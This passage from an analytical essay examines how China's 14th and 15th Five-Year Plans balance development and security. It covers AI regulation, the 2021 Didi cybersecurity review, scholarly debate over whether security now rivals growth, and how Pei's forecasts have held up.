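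The AI article is more closely linked to the Politburo session. The spokesman introduced the article by calling AI a strategic technology that is leading a new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation, almost exactly what Xi had said in April. Chinese officials often repeat this formula, so the similar wording alone proves little. But Xi had also asked for new laws, ethical rules and risk monitoring, and the article provides for all of these six months later.

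The Cybersecurity Law already called for balancing the two goals in 2016, before the plan. Article 4, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), gives "equal emphasis" to cybersecurity and the spread of information technology. The amendment renumbered this article from 3 to 4 but kept its 2016 wording. The law now contains both the old formula and the new one, and the legislators did not explain how they differ.

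### AI in the 15th plan

The Outline of the 15th plan, which the Congress approved in March 2026, gives AI far more space. The comparison below uses EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation from a project on Chinese legal reform.

| Subject | 14th plan (2021) | 15th plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main place | One research field and one digital industry among several | The centre of three chapters on computing, applications and regulation |
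| Research | Theory, chips, deep learning frameworks | More efficient models, AI agents, robots, and paths towards "general AI" |
| Use | Smart products and services | An "AI+" programme for science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation |
| Regulation | Trial rules for a few products; ethics review | Algorithm registration, security assessment, liability rules, and risk management over a system's whole life |
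| Part on national security | AI not named | AI not named |

Development still comes first, and self-reliance remains part of it. Chapter 12 calls for an "independent, controllable" ecosystem of hardware and software. The larger change is in Chapter 14, on regulation. The government promised to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, both of which regulators already required. It also planned a framework of security monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, nearly the same three steps that Xi had listed at the Politburo session. As with data security in 2021, the plan took over measures that officials had already adopted or announced, so it is a good guide to settled policy but probably not the origin of that policy.

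Chapter 14 names only harms that involve people misusing the technology, namely data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. "Full-lifecycle" risk management could also cover accidents and systems that escape their operators' control, but the chapter mentions neither. It provides for rules on the rights and liabilities of developers, operators and users, which would help settle who pays when a system causes damage.

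In the English version from the state broadcaster CGTN, point 50 of the Party Proposal for the 15th plan lists AI among ten "emerging domains" in which China should build up its national security capacity, along with data, biology, nuclear energy, outer space and the polar regions. Chapter 51 of the Outline keeps the emerging fields but drops the list. The drafters may have wanted a shorter text, so the omission need not mean that they disagreed. The list shows that by October 2025 the Party leadership formally counted AI as a field of national security, a question the 14th plan had left open. The other entries suggest a broad idea of capacity, which in space or the deep sea includes being able to operate there as well as being safe from others.

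"Coordinating development and security" no longer appears in the title of the security part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, as the contents list in Hubei Daily's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要* (2026) shows. It is now one of six principles for the whole plan, in the white paper's wording of consolidating security through development and seeking development amid security. Formally, the principle therefore applies to the AI chapters as much as to those on grain or policing.

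The 15th plan also gives AI a larger role in the security system than the 14th, which only hinted at such a role with "intelligentized" policing. Chapter 13 provides for AI in monitoring and early warning, command decisions and real-time response, and the "AI+" programme extends it to workplace safety, disaster relief, public security and cyberspace management. The chapter calls for government use of large language models to be "safe, prudent, and orderly", but sets no comparable condition for AI in policing.

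## Did the part change what the government did, and at what cost?

China tightened its security policy after 2021 and met the plan's targets for grain and energy. Showing that Part Fifteen caused any of this is harder, because new data laws, American export controls and the pandemic came in the same years. Many foreign observers think "coordinating development and security" raised security to the level of growth, while Chinese officials say the two goals strengthen each other. Some scholars suggest that the phrase is loose enough for agencies to apply it as they like.

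### Rival goals, allied goals or a loose phrase

Katja Drinhausen and Helena Legarda of MERICS, a German research institute on China, argued in *"Comprehensive National Security" unleashed* (2022) that security had come to rival growth as a goal. Cheung writes in *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications* that development was by far the top priority from Deng Xiaoping to Hu Jintao, and that Xi raised security "to the same level, if not higher". Yu argues in *China's Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction* (Chatham House, 2025) that every earlier plan since 1978 put nominal growth first, and that the 15th makes economic security an equal priority.

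The best evidence for this view is that the government accepted economic costs for security. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, describes a crackdown on foreign companies that the Ministry of State Security, rather than economic regulators, reportedly led. The legislature widened the definition of espionage in April 2023, the authorities detained employees of at least two foreign firms, and researchers abroad lost access to some Chinese business data. This risked driving away foreign companies that China had long thought it needed for growth.

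But these writers date the change differently. Cheung points to April 2014 and Yu to the 15th plan, while Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security* describes a seven-year campaign, culminating in the 14th plan, to end development's supremacy. If the shift took most of a decade, one part of one plan can't have caused much of it. The 15th plan's Outline also still calls economic development the "central task", an old Party formula that the drafters could have dropped. RSIS's *Beijing's National Security Strategy after the 20th Communist Party Congress*, a seminar summary, makes the more cautious claim that development remains a priority but security can override it. This fits the evidence better, since it doesn't require the two to have equal rank.

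In the official view, development and security do not compete. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* summarizes the argument of Chen Xiangyang, a senior researcher at CICIR, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. Chen Xiangyang says the leadership elevated the principle to correct officials' long-standing habit of putting development ahead of security. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin (2026), similarly argues in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* that neither can last without the other. Some policies do serve both. Better Chinese seeds, for example, can raise harvests and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

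If development and security always went together, officials who pursued growth would also produce security, and the leadership would have nothing to correct. Shangguan, in *Historical Experience of the Communist Party of China*, complains that much Chinese research starts from the premise that the two are unified. The officials who promote the principle of coordinating the two also gain from it. When Chen Wenqing, an earlier minister of state security, praised it in December 2020, the Center for Strategic Translation noted that the practical result was more influence for "Chen and people like him".

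Official statements give some support to the idea that the phrase is vague. Chen Yixin calls development the "primary task" and national security the "number one priority" in the same sentence, so an official could quote whichever half suited the occasion. Greitens comes closest to making this argument. Local officials have numbers for economic performance but only unclear, subjective measures of success in security, and different agencies are likely to weigh the two according to their own missions. *How Beijing Commands* (Green 2023) summarises work by the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang on the Party's deliberate use of vague language, but that work is about slogans in general.

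The phrase may serve to justify both tightening and easing, though neither Greitens nor Ang argues this. In July 2023, the stricter espionage law took effect, and regulators relaxed their draft rules for generative AI while adding a commitment to "equal emphasis on development and security". These events are at least consistent with that reading, but different agencies may simply have been dealing with different problems. Officials also have limited room to interpret the principle, because political security always comes first and the minimums for grain and energy are binding.

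### What word counts can measure

Drinhausen and Legarda supported their argument by counting references to national security in Chinese laws and regulations. This is a reasonable way to trace an idea's spread through the legal system. "National security" (国家安全) is a narrower term than *anquan*, so rules about mine safety need not inflate the total. But the count can rise because the legislature passes more laws or because drafters copy a standard clause from one law to the next. It also gives a passing mention in a law's statement of purpose the same weight as an article that lets an agency block an investment.

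Grünberg and Davey, in *Four key points to keep in view*, also from MERICS, compared how often 14 policy terms appeared in the 14th and 15th plans. "Innovation" and "security" were the most frequent in the new plan, though both appeared slightly less often than in the old one. "AI" appeared five times as often, and "investment" and "consumption" one and a half times as often. Grünberg and Davey do not explain which Chinese words they counted or whether they adjusted for the plans' length. The counts are therefore poor evidence that security matters less than before, or that it matters more than growth.

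Neither count measures enforcement. Measuring it would require figures on how many reviews agencies opened, how many investments they refused and how large their fines were, and China publishes little of this. An agency can also leave a power unused for years and then apply it severely without any change in the law. The cybersecurity review rules had been in force for a year before the public saw how severely they could affect a large company.

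### The Didi case

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, less than four months after the Congress approved the plan. It raised about 4.4 billion dollars. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it said the company's main app was collecting personal data illegally and ordered app stores to remove it. Seven agencies, including the Ministry of State Security, began an on-site inspection on 16 July.

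The review lasted a year. On 21 July 2022 the regulator fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion dollars, and its two top executives 1 million yuan each. It listed sixteen violations, including excessive collection of passengers' facial recognition data and of screenshots from their phones. The regulator also said that Didi's data processing had created serious risks to national security, but it kept the details secret, so outsiders can't assess that claim.

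The regulator based its review of Didi on the National Security Law of 2015, the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and review measures from April 2020, all of which predate the Party Proposal. For the fine, it also relied on the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both of which took effect during the review. The Personal Information Protection Law probably explains the size of the fine, since it allows penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's annual revenue and Didi's fine was close to that limit. The highest fine under the Data Security Law is 10 million yuan.

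Didi's investors lost far more than the amount of the fine. The company sold its shares at 14 dollars each, and they had fallen by more than 80 percent when it left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022. Since February 2022, the regulator has also required any platform with personal data on more than a million users to pass a cybersecurity review before it lists abroad.

The regulator's announcements don't link the case to Part Fifteen. The new rule on foreign listings fits the plan's calls for security and cybersecurity reviews, but the regulator already had the powers it used against Didi. The plan could have made officials more willing to accept heavy losses for investors, yet there are simpler explanations. Beijing had been disciplining its big technology companies since it halted the listing of the payments firm Ant Group in November 2020, and the press reported that Didi had listed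 in New York even though officials had urged it to wait. The case is good evidence that the government would put security before a company's market value, but it does little to show that the plan was the reason.

### Pei's forecast and the record to 2025

Pei (2021) made the most detailed early argument about the wider costs in *Threading the Needle*, published in June 2021. Pei argued that the drafters had added security goals to a familiar development plan without settling the conflicts between the two. For most of the period since Mao, China had accepted less security in exchange for the efficiency of trade. To reverse this, it would have to cut or limit ties with the most efficient producers and spend heavily in sectors where it had no comparative advantage. Foreign companies would respond by reducing their dependence on China.

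Pei also expected problems at home. Local governments would present doubtful projects as essential to security to win funds, and the plan favoured large firms, mostly state-owned, with a disappointing record of innovation. Security would also compete for money with pensions, health care, the armed forces and any serious effort to raise household incomes. Even success might be a "Pyrrhic victory" that left China with a less efficient economy and technology cut off from the rest of the world.

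The warning about household demand has held up best. Pei noted that household consumption was only about 44 percent of GDP in 2018 and that the plan had no specific policies for raising incomes. Five years later, the EUCLERA translation of the 15th plan, which otherwise praises the government's record, describes demand as "sluggish" and the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand as "acute". The cause is less clear, since the same document reports that incomes per person grew by 5.4 percent a year. The Strategist's *China’s five-year plan confronts economic reform amid geopolitical competition* (2025) attributes the property crash to limits on developers' debt that regulators introduced in 2020, before the plan was in force. Households that lost wealth in the crash had good reason to spend less, whatever the government did about supply chains.

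The evidence on foreign investment also leans toward Pei's view. The Party Proposal for the 15th plan responds to declining foreign reinvestment by promising equal treatment and secure data flows, but The Strategist notes that the previous plan made some of the same promises. The crackdown Greitens describes probably discouraged investment, though slower growth and American pressure also gave companies reasons to invest less.

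The forecast of isolation has proved largely wrong. China's goods trade surplus reached about 1.2 trillion dollars in 2025, according to Chinese customs figures, so its industry had hardly withdrawn from world trade. Grünberg and Davey judge that China has fulfilled many of its technology plans, and they warn European companies to expect growing competition. Pei also gave little weight to the bargaining power that control of supply chains can bring, but Yu observes that China's manufacturing base and near-monopoly over critical minerals gave it leverage in its trade disputes with the United States and Europe.

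The claim about efficiency is much harder to test. The economy grew by 5 percent in 2025, at the bottom of the 5 to 6 percent range that Pei had thought likely for the decade, but no one can observe how fast it would have grown with less emphasis on security. Waste by local governments is also hard to attribute to that emphasis. Under the 15th plan, officials must monitor production capacity and curb "vicious competition" between companies, which suggests that many had built the same kinds of factories. The plan gives no figure for how many of those projects had won support in the name of security.

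The policy may harm some people who gain little from it. Yu worries that the push into advanced industry will leave behind workers who trained for jobs in property and services, and finds little detail in the Proposal about where new jobs will come from.

### What the 15th plan kept, raised and moved

The principle's rank changed less between the plans than official commentary suggests. The 14th plan included the phrase in its guiding thought and mentioned development and security again under a principle about "systems thinking". The 15th plan removes the phrase from the guiding thought and makes it a separate principle, the last of six. The change makes the principle more visible, but it already applied to the whole of the 14th plan.

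Under the new principle, officials must prepare for worst-case scenarios and protect China's "new development paradigm" with a "new security architecture". Greitens links the phrase "new security architecture" to the unpublished National Security Strategy for 2021–2025, which the Politburo approved in November 2021. Some of the 15th plan's language on security therefore probably came through security policy rather than from the 14th plan. Events abroad also influenced that language. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Decoding China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that the Outline of March 2026 describes the world more darkly than the Proposal of five months earlier, and adds a line about security problems becoming more acute.

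The two security indicators stayed binding, and the government raised both:

| Indicator | Target for 2025 | Level in 2025 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain capacity (million tonnes a year) | More than 650 | 695 | About 725 |
| Energy capacity (billion tonnes of coal equivalent a year) | More than 4.6 | 5.13 | 5.8 |

The new grain target requires growth of about 4 percent over five years, whereas the old one required none. The energy target requires growth of about 13 percent over the same period. There is still no five-year figure for economic growth.

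The 15th plan goes further than the 14th in other areas. Pei had been surprised to find no defences against American financial sanctions in the 14th. The 15th promises stronger efforts against sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction" (one country's use of its laws against conduct in another), but does not specify them. It also provides for backup capacity for key industries in a "national strategic hinterland". Spare factories are expensive in normal years, so this is a clear case of the trade-off Pei described.

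The security part, now Part Fourteen, also includes subjects previously covered in other parts of the plan. Cybersecurity, which the 14th plan covered mainly under the digital economy, has a section in the chapter on economic security. Social governance, the Party's term for managing communities and local disputes, has moved there from the part on people's livelihoods. Its chapter covers volunteers, citizens' hotlines and Party branches in private companies as well as crime and petitions. The 13th plan did the opposite and put national security under social governance.
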